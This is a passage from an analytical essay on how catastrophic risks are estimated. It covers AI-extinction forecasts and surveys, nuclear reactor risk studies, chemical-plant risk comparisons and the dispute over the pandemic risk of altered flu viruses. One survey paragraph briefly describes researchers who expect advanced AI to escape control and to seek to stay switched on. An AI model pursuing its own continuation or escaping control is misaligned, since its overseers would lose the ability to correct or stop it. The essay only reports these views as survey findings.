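When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules: predicting no change, and predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

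Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

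This seems to favour the experts, and superforecasters whose low estimates of AI risk depended on slow progress now have a reason to reconsider. But advances in the same language models probably drove most of these results, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but there they were less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps the specialists in each field simply expected more change, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for carbon capture.

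Predicting how well AI will score on a maths benchmark is also very different from predicting extinction. The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, luck strongly affects each person's score, so the analysis could have missed a modest link. For now, neither the worried nor the unworried forecasters can cite their short-term accuracy as support for their views.

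### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can reach many more people than tournaments, which recruit people willing to forecast for months. The group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers, and in late 2023 it questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of them gave catastrophic outcomes from AI a chance of more than 10%.

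To find out what lay behind such differences, Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. People in the first regarded AI as a controllable tool and were more likely to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others exaggerate catastrophic risks. People in the second regarded advanced AI as an agent that might escape control and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

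Safety researchers strongly disagreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. These differences resemble those between toxicologists with different employers, but the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded Field's project.

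Many respondents did not know the concepts that safety researchers use. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) The least concerned people were the least familiar with such ideas. For example, 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

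Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than from disagreement with it. This conclusion rests on a weak correlation (−0.23) between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could likewise attribute their concern to ignorance.

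Field's experiment gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three warned of dangers from technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. None of the warnings changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. A few minutes of reading can't replace years of study, but the tournament's participants didn't converge after months of discussion either. If the sceptics had merely lacked a few facts, the texts or the discussion should have had more effect.

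Selection is easier to see than community influence. Nine out of ten people didn't reply to Field's invitation, and those who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The tournament's expert group had a similar problem. These studies therefore give good evidence that the choice of participants affects the reported numbers, but they can't show how much their communities influenced the participants. Researchers could learn more by surveying new machine learning students before some of them join safety groups and again a few years later.

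### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question can also change the answer. When the tournament's organisers asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

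According to titotal, people anchored on the numbers the question suggested. Someone asked for a percentage usually thinks of figures between 1 and 99, while odds bring lotteries to mind. But the organisers had changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. At least one of the two answers must be wildly wrong, though the lower one isn't necessarily better.

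Nobody repeated the test on the tournament's experts or superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting personally, expected the effect to be smaller for them because they had more settled views or more practice with probabilities. That is plausible, but wording does affect AI researchers' forecasts. The AI Impacts survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2047 and the second by 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

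titotal also describes a kind of false modesty. Asked about the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption within 50 years, someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might say 5%, because going lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. A person can know very little about an event and still have good reason to think it extremely unlikely. The same habit could raise estimates of extinction from AI, though AI has no geological record to reveal the mistake.

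### What "more than 10%" can support

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade, which was much higher than most of the estimates above. The median estimate among the tournament's AI experts had been a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100.

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems make the forecasts, offers a more recent comparison. The economics writer Tim Harford reported in a Financial Times column of 23 September 2026 that these systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that everyone dies within ten years is more than double the project's upper figure for 2050. The two estimates can't both be right, because everyone dying within ten years would mean at least a billion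 deaths by 2050. Neither Hubinger nor the AI forecasters have a record of predicting catastrophes.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that policymakers should not rely on any estimate of the probability of existential risk from AI. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and reissued in 2026, describes three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic. One is induction, which requires a reference class of similar past events. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

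A deductive estimate derives a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact this way because they understand how asteroids move. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies, governments and future machines will behave.

That leaves estimates based on the forecaster's judgement. As with other rare disasters, there is no record to check that judgement against. The tournament's short-term results also did not show whose long-term estimates deserved more trust.

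Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on political grounds, that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one. Their example is a ban on openly releasing AI models, which would burden particular people and companies. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they don't oppose forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI progress.

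The usual reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number, because its decisions imply one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe, and the government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. These figures are invented, but with them the rule is worth its cost if the probability p of the catastrophe satisfies

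p > $10 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%

A government that accepts the other figures and still rejects the rule is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%. titotal reports a blunter version of this argument, popular among effective altruists: it is sometimes better to base a decision on a made-up number than to make up the decision itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a judgement of this kind. They note that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, and they expect readers to dismiss a prediction that aliens will land within ten years. Readers dismiss it because they think a landing is very unlikely, even though they have no reference class of invasions and no theory of aliens. So a rough subjective probability can be good enough for some decisions. The political objection isn't decisive either, because a government that does nothing may expose people to a danger they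 never accepted.

But the reply doesn't justify Hubinger's number, because the calculation gives a threshold, and an official needs only to judge whether the risk is above or below it. With a threshold of 0.1%, the rule is justified on either the concerned group's estimate of 20% or the sceptics' 0.12%, though only just on the sceptics'. If the rule cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 10%, and the decision would depend almost entirely on which group was right. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning therefore applies most strongly to expensive or restrictive policies, which need precise estimates that nobody can justify. Some of the sceptics in the 2023 study saw the point about cheaper measures, and one wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance.

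Even with an accurate probability, an official might have little idea what to do. Harford recalls a story about a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even if the forecast was exactly right, the planners could not have learned from it that much of this power would be in laptops and game consoles, which the company did not sell. Similarly, a government can't tell from Hubinger's 10% whether to prepare for an engineered virus or for an AI system that takes control of weapons.

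## Engineering risk assessments compared with each other and with accident records

Quantitative risk assessment works best for systems that engineers have already built. For a reactor or a chemical plant, they can trace how an accident would develop, look up how often many of the parts fail, and work out which sequences of failures contribute most to the total risk. Others can check the result by having several teams assess the same plant or by counting the accidents that follow.

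### How the Reactor Safety Study reached its number

In 1957 American officials estimated how much harm a large reactor accident could do, but nobody then thought its likelihood could be calculated. The Atomic Energy Commission decided to try in 1972, with a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. Earlier estimates had been very inconsistent. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission's Stephen Hanauer supported the idea but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in 1975, published the *Reactor Safety Study* that October. Engineers usually call it by its report number, WASH-1400.

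The calculation had four steps:

1. The team listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and estimated how often each would happen.
2. For each one, they drew an event tree that branched according to whether each safety system worked.
3. They used fault trees to estimate how often each system would fail, from the failure rates of its parts.
4. They multiplied the probabilities along each path and added up the paths that ended in a melted core.

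Suppose, to use invented figures, that a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year) and that emergency cooling fails after one in 100 of these breaks. That path leads to one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team added up many such paths and got a total of about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. They thought this was right to within a factor of five, or between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000.

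The team studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic device that many of the others lacked. The device cut the calculated chance of a meltdown after a failed emergency shutdown by a factor of ten.

### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

The NRC said in a press release that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. After complaints from Congress, it asked a group of critics, defenders and newcomers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) accepted the method and rejected the claim that the trees were fundamentally flawed, because a tree is only a way of applying logic. They also defended using experts' opinions where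 data were missing, since the betting odds on horses agree remarkably well with race results over the long run. Rasmussen's team had used such opinions only for single steps, never for the overall chance of a core melt. Forecasters of human extinction have to make that kind of overall judgement. For many steps, the opinions came from people familiar with that type of event. But nobody had experience of a reactor's pressure vessel failing, and Lewis and colleagues wanted extra caution about results that depended heavily on guesses made without such experience.

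Lewis and colleagues rejected the claimed precision and were sure only that the uncertainty was larger than a factor of five. They could not say whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, because they had found errors in both directions. The team had not counted operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which made the estimate too pessimistic, but had dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, which may have made it too optimistic. Lewis and colleagues also found the report so hard to follow that outside experts could not review it properly.

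One calculation particularly annoyed them. Operators stop a reactor by inserting control rods, and the team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in 100 affects all three, they fail together once in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two answers:

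√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion

The ordinary average would have been about one in 2 million, 500 times higher, and there was no evidence for preferring one average to the other. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind", wrote Lewis and colleagues, who would have preferred an upper and a lower limit. The error in the estimate for the whole shutdown system was probably much smaller. Inspectors at a German reactor of American design had once found the system out of order, and on that evidence its failure rate was four or five times the figure in WASH-1400.

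By 1978, large commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. This record was too short to show whether the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year or ten times higher, since the chance of seeing no melts was 98.5% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that analysts could ever show with much confidence that the rate was far below the upper limit implied by operating experience.

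In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a new policy statement (Hendrie, 1979). In it, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, which was the part most people had read, and said it no longer regarded the figure for overall risk as reliable. But it supported wider use of the method, and let its staff use the study's figures to compare designs, though not as the main basis for a decision. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the utilities fund, thought Lewis's group had been too harsh on the study's numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that they were at most four times too optimistic and more probably too pessimistic.

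### Pumps that fail together

Shared causes matter even more when the individual parts are reliable. Suppose that each pump in the earlier two-pump cooling system fails only once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose that 5% of pump failures have a cause that stops both, such as a technician who has reassembled them both wrongly. The chance of losing both is then about

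0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000 demands

This is 50 times the first answer, and it matches the core-melt figure only by coincidence. A third pump would cut the chance of all the pumps failing independently to one in a billion, but it would not help against a cause that stops all three. The answer depends more on the 5% as pumps are added or made more reliable.

Engineers call these common-cause failures. Even if 100 plants each tested such a pair of pumps every month, the tests would reveal a double failure only about once in 17 years. If the true share were 1% instead of 5%, they would reveal one about every 83 years. For decades, the analysts would have to rely on judgement or on data from other equipment.

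In March 1975 a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that should have been independent of one another. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and their only source of cooling water was a pump meant for the control rods. They repaired the valves in time. Rasmussen's team later tried to calculate how close the plant had come to a core melt, which depended on how likely the last four valves had been to fail sooner. They used a standard formula in which the chance of failure before time t is 1 − e^(−t/t₀), where t₀ is the average lifetime. They set t₀ to the five and a half hours that the valves had lasted, and got 63%. But because t and t₀ were the same, the formula would have given 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, however long the valves had lasted.

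### Several teams, one plant

In the late 1980s the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, in Italy, asked eleven teams to assess the risks of the same ammonia plant, and their estimates differed by orders of magnitude. The aim was to compare the teams' methods, measure the uncertainties and identify their sources, according to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects. One team, from the consultancy Technica, planned to analyse the plant twice, first with its software's default settings and then in more detail, according to another CORDIS entry.

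About ten years later, seven teams assessed a very similar ammonia store in a project called ASSURANCE. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once and could all see the answers to one another's questions. Six of them estimated how many times a year each of eleven accidents would happen. They then repeated the calculation with some shared assumptions, such as pipe lengths and the number of deliveries. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest for five of the accidents.

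| Accident | First calculation | With shared assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 50 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,000 |

The teams had disagreed about the pipe mostly because they had made different assumptions about it. One had considered 10 metres of pipe and others as much as 900, and some had allowed for it being used only part of the year. We can learn little about risk assessment in general from this disagreement, because a team with better access to the plant would have known these details.

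The disagreement about the truck's unloading arm was more serious. Most teams took a failure rate from a handbook or database. One team listed four ways the arm could come loose, including the truck driving off too early and someone connecting the flanges badly. They found data for only one and guessed the rest, and the guesses made up nearly all of their estimate. The exercise doesn't show whether they were the most thorough team or just the most pessimistic.

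Lauridsen and colleagues wrote that, with this one exception, shared assumptions had reduced the differences to one or two orders of magnitude. But in their own figures, the estimates for four of the eleven accidents differ by a factor of more than 100. For the truck's tank, the differences grew because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one.

Many of the remaining differences came from the analysts' choices. They used different databases, or took different numbers from the same one. They disagreed about whether to include damage from outside and whether to add a correction for corrosion and vibration. Lauridsen and colleagues attributed such choices partly to national traditions and to regulators who prescribe values. These differences are some of the best evidence that community rules affect engineering estimates, since the teams had the same plant and file. But Britain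 supplied two teams and five other countries supplied one each, so the exercise can't separate the effects of a country's rules from those of a team's habits.

The teams agreed more closely on which accidents were most and least likely. In the first calculation, all six teams that estimated probabilities ranked the bursting of a truck's tank as least likely, and four ranked an accident at the ship's unloading arm as most likely. In the second, all six ranked the ship's arm first, but only four still ranked the truck's tank last. The seventh team counted the safety barriers against each accident instead, without considering how often each barrier would fail. As a result, its ranking was nearly the opposite, with the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least likely. The agreement among the other six is only modest support for their method, because most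 people would guess that a connection comes loose more often than a steel tank bursts.

The teams also differed over how far the ammonia would spread. Their estimates of how much would evaporate if a ship's tank broke open on the water ranged from 8% to 60%. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the tank vanished and released everything at once, while others assumed that the concrete wall around it would hold the liquid. To keep houses out of the area where the yearly risk of death exceeded 1 in 100,000, a planner would have needed a radius of 125 metres on one team's figures and 1,310 metres on another's. For a limit of 1 in a million, the radius varied less, from 820 to 1,676 metres.

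An organisation that hires only one team would not see this disagreement. The team would report its own range of uncertainty, but an earlier European exercise found that each team's range was much narrower than the differences between teams' estimates.

### Predicted and actual core melts

Reactors now have a long enough record to compare with the prediction. By the end of 2011, the world's commercial power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Five had suffered a core melt: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The rate depends heavily on what we count, as the table shows (the reactor-years are approximate).

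| What is counted | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All commercial reactors, including partial melting of fuel | 8 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,800 |
| All commercial reactors | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Without reactors of the Chernobyl type | 4 | 14,100 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Also without Japan | 1 | 12,600 | 1 in 12,600 |
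| United States only | 1 | 3,600 | 1 in 3,600 |

The first row adds Fermi 1, near Detroit, where some fuel melted in 1966, and the French plant at Saint-Laurent, where some fuel melted in one reactor in 1969 and in another in 1980.

Most of these rates are several times higher than 1 in 20,000, but they are based on so few accidents that the evidence against the prediction is weaker than they make it look. The three melts at Fukushima had one cause, so it is fairer to count them as a single accident. If the true accident rate was 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more in 14,500 reactor-years would be about 4%. WASH-1400 covered only American plants, which at the same rate would have had about a one in six chance of at least one core melt by 2011, so Three Mile Island does not refute it. Stopping the count just after an accident also inflates the rate. Commercial reactors worldwide have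 since passed 20,000 reactor-years in total without another core melt, which lowers their rate to about 1 in 4,000.

Lewis's group looks right about the uncertainty. The worldwide record fits the pessimistic end of the range Rasmussen's team gave, or something a little worse, and doesn't fit the middle well. The NRC later updated and extended Rasmussen's study by assessing five plants, and Rasmussen noted that the new core-melt estimates agreed closely with his. But the analysts on both studies used the same kind of trees, so they could have made the same mistakes.

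### Explaining accidents away

The sociologist John Downer thinks that experts and officials rarely treat accidents as evidence against the methods used to assess risk. *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) describes how they protect their confidence in reactor safety calculations after an accident. They may say that the accident did not contradict the calculation, or that the plant was too unlike other plants to matter. They may also blame people for breaking rules that the calculation assumed they would follow, or accept that the calculation was wrong but say that engineers have since corrected it. Downer worries that if one of these explanations is always available, no accident can show that the calculations are unreliable.

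Each explanation can be true. The Chernobyl reactor's power could rise as its cooling water boiled away, an instability that American reactors don't have, and it had no strong containment building. A risk estimate for a reactor in Pennsylvania should account for these differences. Downer's argument would be too strong if it meant that engineers should treat all reactors as alike.

The fair way to exclude an accident is to leave out every reactor of the same kind, including its accident-free years. Doing this for Chernobyl hardly changes the rate of core melts, because it removes only one melt and about 400 reactor-years. Leaving out Japan because its regulator was lax changes the rate much more. If someone then left out Three Mile Island because American operators reformed their training afterwards, the record would contain no core melts. Downer's criticism applies well to exclusions like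 these, which people justify only after the accident. Analysts could fairly leave out Japanese plants now if they had called them unusually dangerous and given them higher risk estimates before 2011. In future, analysts could avoid the problem by saying in advance which accidents would count against their estimates.

### How a doubtful total can still be useful

George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer at MIT who later became an NRC commissioner, defended these assessments in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004). He wrote that because analysts have to examine thousands of possible accidents, including ones with several failures at once, they find weak points that engineers working on separate systems would miss. He accepted that the methods deal badly with some things, such as design errors and an organisation's attitude to safety, so he wanted officials to treat the results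 as only one source of information for their decisions.

The best evidence for his view comes from Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply. At the time, regulators worried most about the sudden break of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks, minor disturbances and human error accounted for much of the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. Rasmussen's team had also found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one type of reactor, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. Neither finding depended on whether the total risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

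The same study also missed or played down some important dangers. Rasmussen's team judged that fires and earthquakes added very little to the risk, but Lewis and colleagues were not convinced. The team also treated tsunamis as negligible, because designers of coastal plants had to allow for the largest waves. At Fukushima the wave was much higher than the designers had allowed for. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, has similarly criticised later plant assessments for assuming that ageing parts would cause no damage and that reactor vessels could not fail, and for expecting workers to make far fewer mistakes than they do.

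A study's ranking of dangers is more reliable than its total only if its errors are similar throughout. If every failure rate is three times too low, the order of simple failures stays the same, but overlooking shared causes can change the order because they affect backup systems far more than single parts. Suppose the same plant has the two pumps described above and a single valve that fails once in 100,000 demands. An analyst who treats the pumps as independent will conclude that the valve is ten times more likely to fail than the pair, and the owner will spend money on the valve. If 5% of pump failures have a shared cause, the pair is actually five times more likely to fail than the valve, and the money should have gone to the pumps. An analyst can guard against this by repeating the ranking with several values for the shared failures and reporting which items change places.

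## Calculating the risk of events that have never happened

Researchers have calculated the probability that an altered virus will escape and kill millions, and that a physics experiment will destroy the Earth. Neither has ever happened, so they can't compare their predictions with past events, as reactor analysts can with a few core melts. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 claims of this kind about 13 hazards and rated the methods behind them.

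### Where the numbers come from

Many of these calculations extend a pattern from small events to large ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that outbreaks killing at least 1,000 people happen once every ten years and outbreaks killing at least 10,000 happen once every hundred. If every tenfold increase in deaths makes outbreaks ten times rarer, outbreaks killing at least a billion people should happen once every 10 million years. But nothing in the data shows that the pattern continues that far.

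The historical record can also lead analysts to underestimate a risk. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that a century of observations will contain no hit. Counting near misses helps. With human extinction, there is the further problem that people could never find one in their own past, however likely it had been. Researchers call this the anthropic shadow.

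The doomsday argument estimates the risk of human extinction without using evidence about particular hazards. It treats the present as a random moment in human history, which gives a 2.5% chance that we are living in the last fortieth of it. If people have existed for 200,000 years, the last fortieth would be about 5,100 years long, so humanity has a 2.5% chance of ending within that time. Another version gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century. Beard and colleagues thought such arguments could at best supply a starting probability for people to update, but the starting probability matters a great deal when there is little evidence to update it with.

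They rated each method on a scale from very low to high. The table shows six of the ten.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doomsday and similar arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extending a pattern, or a simple model | Low | Low | High | Low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
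| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Structured expert elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapting a large scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

These ratings are informal judgements, but they suggest that weak estimates are common partly because the easiest methods are also the least rigorous. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data or a model.

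Researchers also keep using weak estimates after better ones appear. Beard and colleagues found them repeating poor and even discredited figures, both in academic papers and in work for the public. For example, people who study existential risk often cite one estimate of how frequently supervolcanoes erupt, although it is higher than most others and many volcanologists consider it pessimistic. Some estimates are biased in the other direction. Martin Hellman, who estimated the risk of nuclear war, said openly that he chose his evidence to avoid seeming "alarmist".

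An expert's reputation seems to help weak estimates stay in use. According to Beard and colleagues, people often accept a figure from one well-known person more readily than a group's combined judgement. Researchers who admit uncertainty risk looking less credible, and those who set out their reasoning make it easier for others to find mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but the review didn't test it by tracing who had cited which figure and why.

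The review also describes an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious disease experts how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people. Many at first denied it could happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events can be catastrophic, asked what made this one impossible, and had them imagine what such a disease would be like. All but one then accepted it was possible, and the group reached reasonable agreement. They still refused to let him quote them because they thought even discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations, so a survey of published estimates would have missed their views.

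### Altered influenza viruses

In the early 2010s Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations might allow bird flu to start a human pandemic. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape and start one.

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that risk by multiplying two probabilities. The first was the chance that somebody working in a high-containment laboratory would catch the virus. American records from 2004 to 2010 showed four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. The second was the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak, which they put at between 5% and 60%. The product was a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic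 for each year a laboratory did this work.

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, quotes a summary that converts this into 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (The summary says the mildest pandemic would kill 2 million people, but its lower total requires about 20 million.)

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier started from the same records and multiplied the same two probabilities. He concluded that his own laboratory would cause an outbreak far less than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk "negligible". The table shows why the two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million.

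| Fouchier's change to the calculation | How many times lower it makes the risk |
| --- | --- |
| Counting only viral infections, and only ten workers | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and other precautions | 10 |
| Vaccinating staff | 3 |
| Giving antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 |
| Less virus shed by treated and vaccinated staff | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| A virus that spreads less easily than a pandemic strain | 2 |

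The first four changes make a worker's infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make an outbreak from an infected worker 20,000 times less likely. The figures for vaccines and drugs come from studies of how well they prevent flu. But Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew how much the cabinets and other precautions helped, and assumed "at least a factor of 10". For quarantine, he reasoned that an adult normally meets about 100 people in five days, while a quarantined worker would meet at most a partner.

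Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed nearly every line of Fouchier's calculation. Fouchier had taken the absence of viral infections in the American records to mean a rate below one in 70,000 worker-years. But by a standard statistical rule, when no events are recorded, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of years observed. At the laboratories of one American institute, three workers caught infections in 634,500 hours of high-containment work. This is about a 1% chance of infection per full-time year of work, more than 600 times Fouchier's starting figure.

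They also accused him of counting some protection twice, since many of the workers in the original records had already received vaccines and prompt treatment. Based on clinical studies, they thought drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They called the factor of ten for precautions arbitrary.

Their most important objection was that several safeguards could fail together. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure, and in many past laboratory infections nobody had identified the cause. Fouchier's factors of 5 and 100 for these safeguards imply a 500-fold reduction in risk. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed (an invented figure), the reduction is only about tenfold, because neither safeguard protects against the unnoticed cases, and his estimate of the risk becomes about 50 times higher. Multiplying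 the factors as if they were independent is the same mistake as treating two pumps with a shared maintenance crew as independent. In three recent American incidents, staff had also sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was harmless, so the precautions inside no longer applied.

Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may not describe an unusually careful one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a risk assessment should allow for his precautions. But they wanted impartial assessors to decide how much those precautions reduced the risk, and thought it reckless to assume that an unmeasured safeguard reduced it by a large round factor. The disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Both sides also had positions to defend, since Fouchier did the research and held a related patent, while Lipsitch and Inglesby had called for a moratorium.

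The claim that ferret viruses may spread poorly among people is a problem for Fouchier because, if it is true, the experiments are safer but less useful for predicting human pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave the example of ferret experiments that produce a virus dangerous to people only a quarter of the time. The risk would be a quarter as large, but health officials who used the results to decide which natural viruses to fight would choose the wrong ones three times out of four.

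### What the American government did

The White House had already paused funding for research of this kind in 2014. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain that the National Institutes of Health then hired their firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits independently. Much of Gryphon's 2016 report compared altered viruses with the ordinary ones that laboratories already handled. A comparison needs less information than an absolute estimate. If both kinds of virus escape equally often, the analyst can say which is more dangerous without knowing how often they escape.

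Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) nonetheless used the report to calculate an absolute risk in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They took from it a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in American research would cause a pandemic. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied the result by four, assuming that three-quarters of the research takes place abroad, which gave 0.016% to 0.8% per year. This last step also assumes that foreign laboratories are as safe as American ones.

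The American range covers a whole country, so it isn't directly comparable with estimates for one laboratory. But even if 100 laboratories shared the lowest figure equally, each one's risk would be thousands of times higher than Fouchier estimated for his own. Independent analysis therefore produced estimates much closer to the critics', though they still spanned a fiftyfold range.

The government's review ended in early 2017 with guidance on how agencies should vet proposals to make dangerous viruses more dangerous. In December 2017 the National Institutes of Health lifted the pause, and officials began to judge such proposals individually. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government wrote a stricter policy. None of these decisions set a maximum acceptable probability of a pandemic.

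### Safety limits for particle colliders

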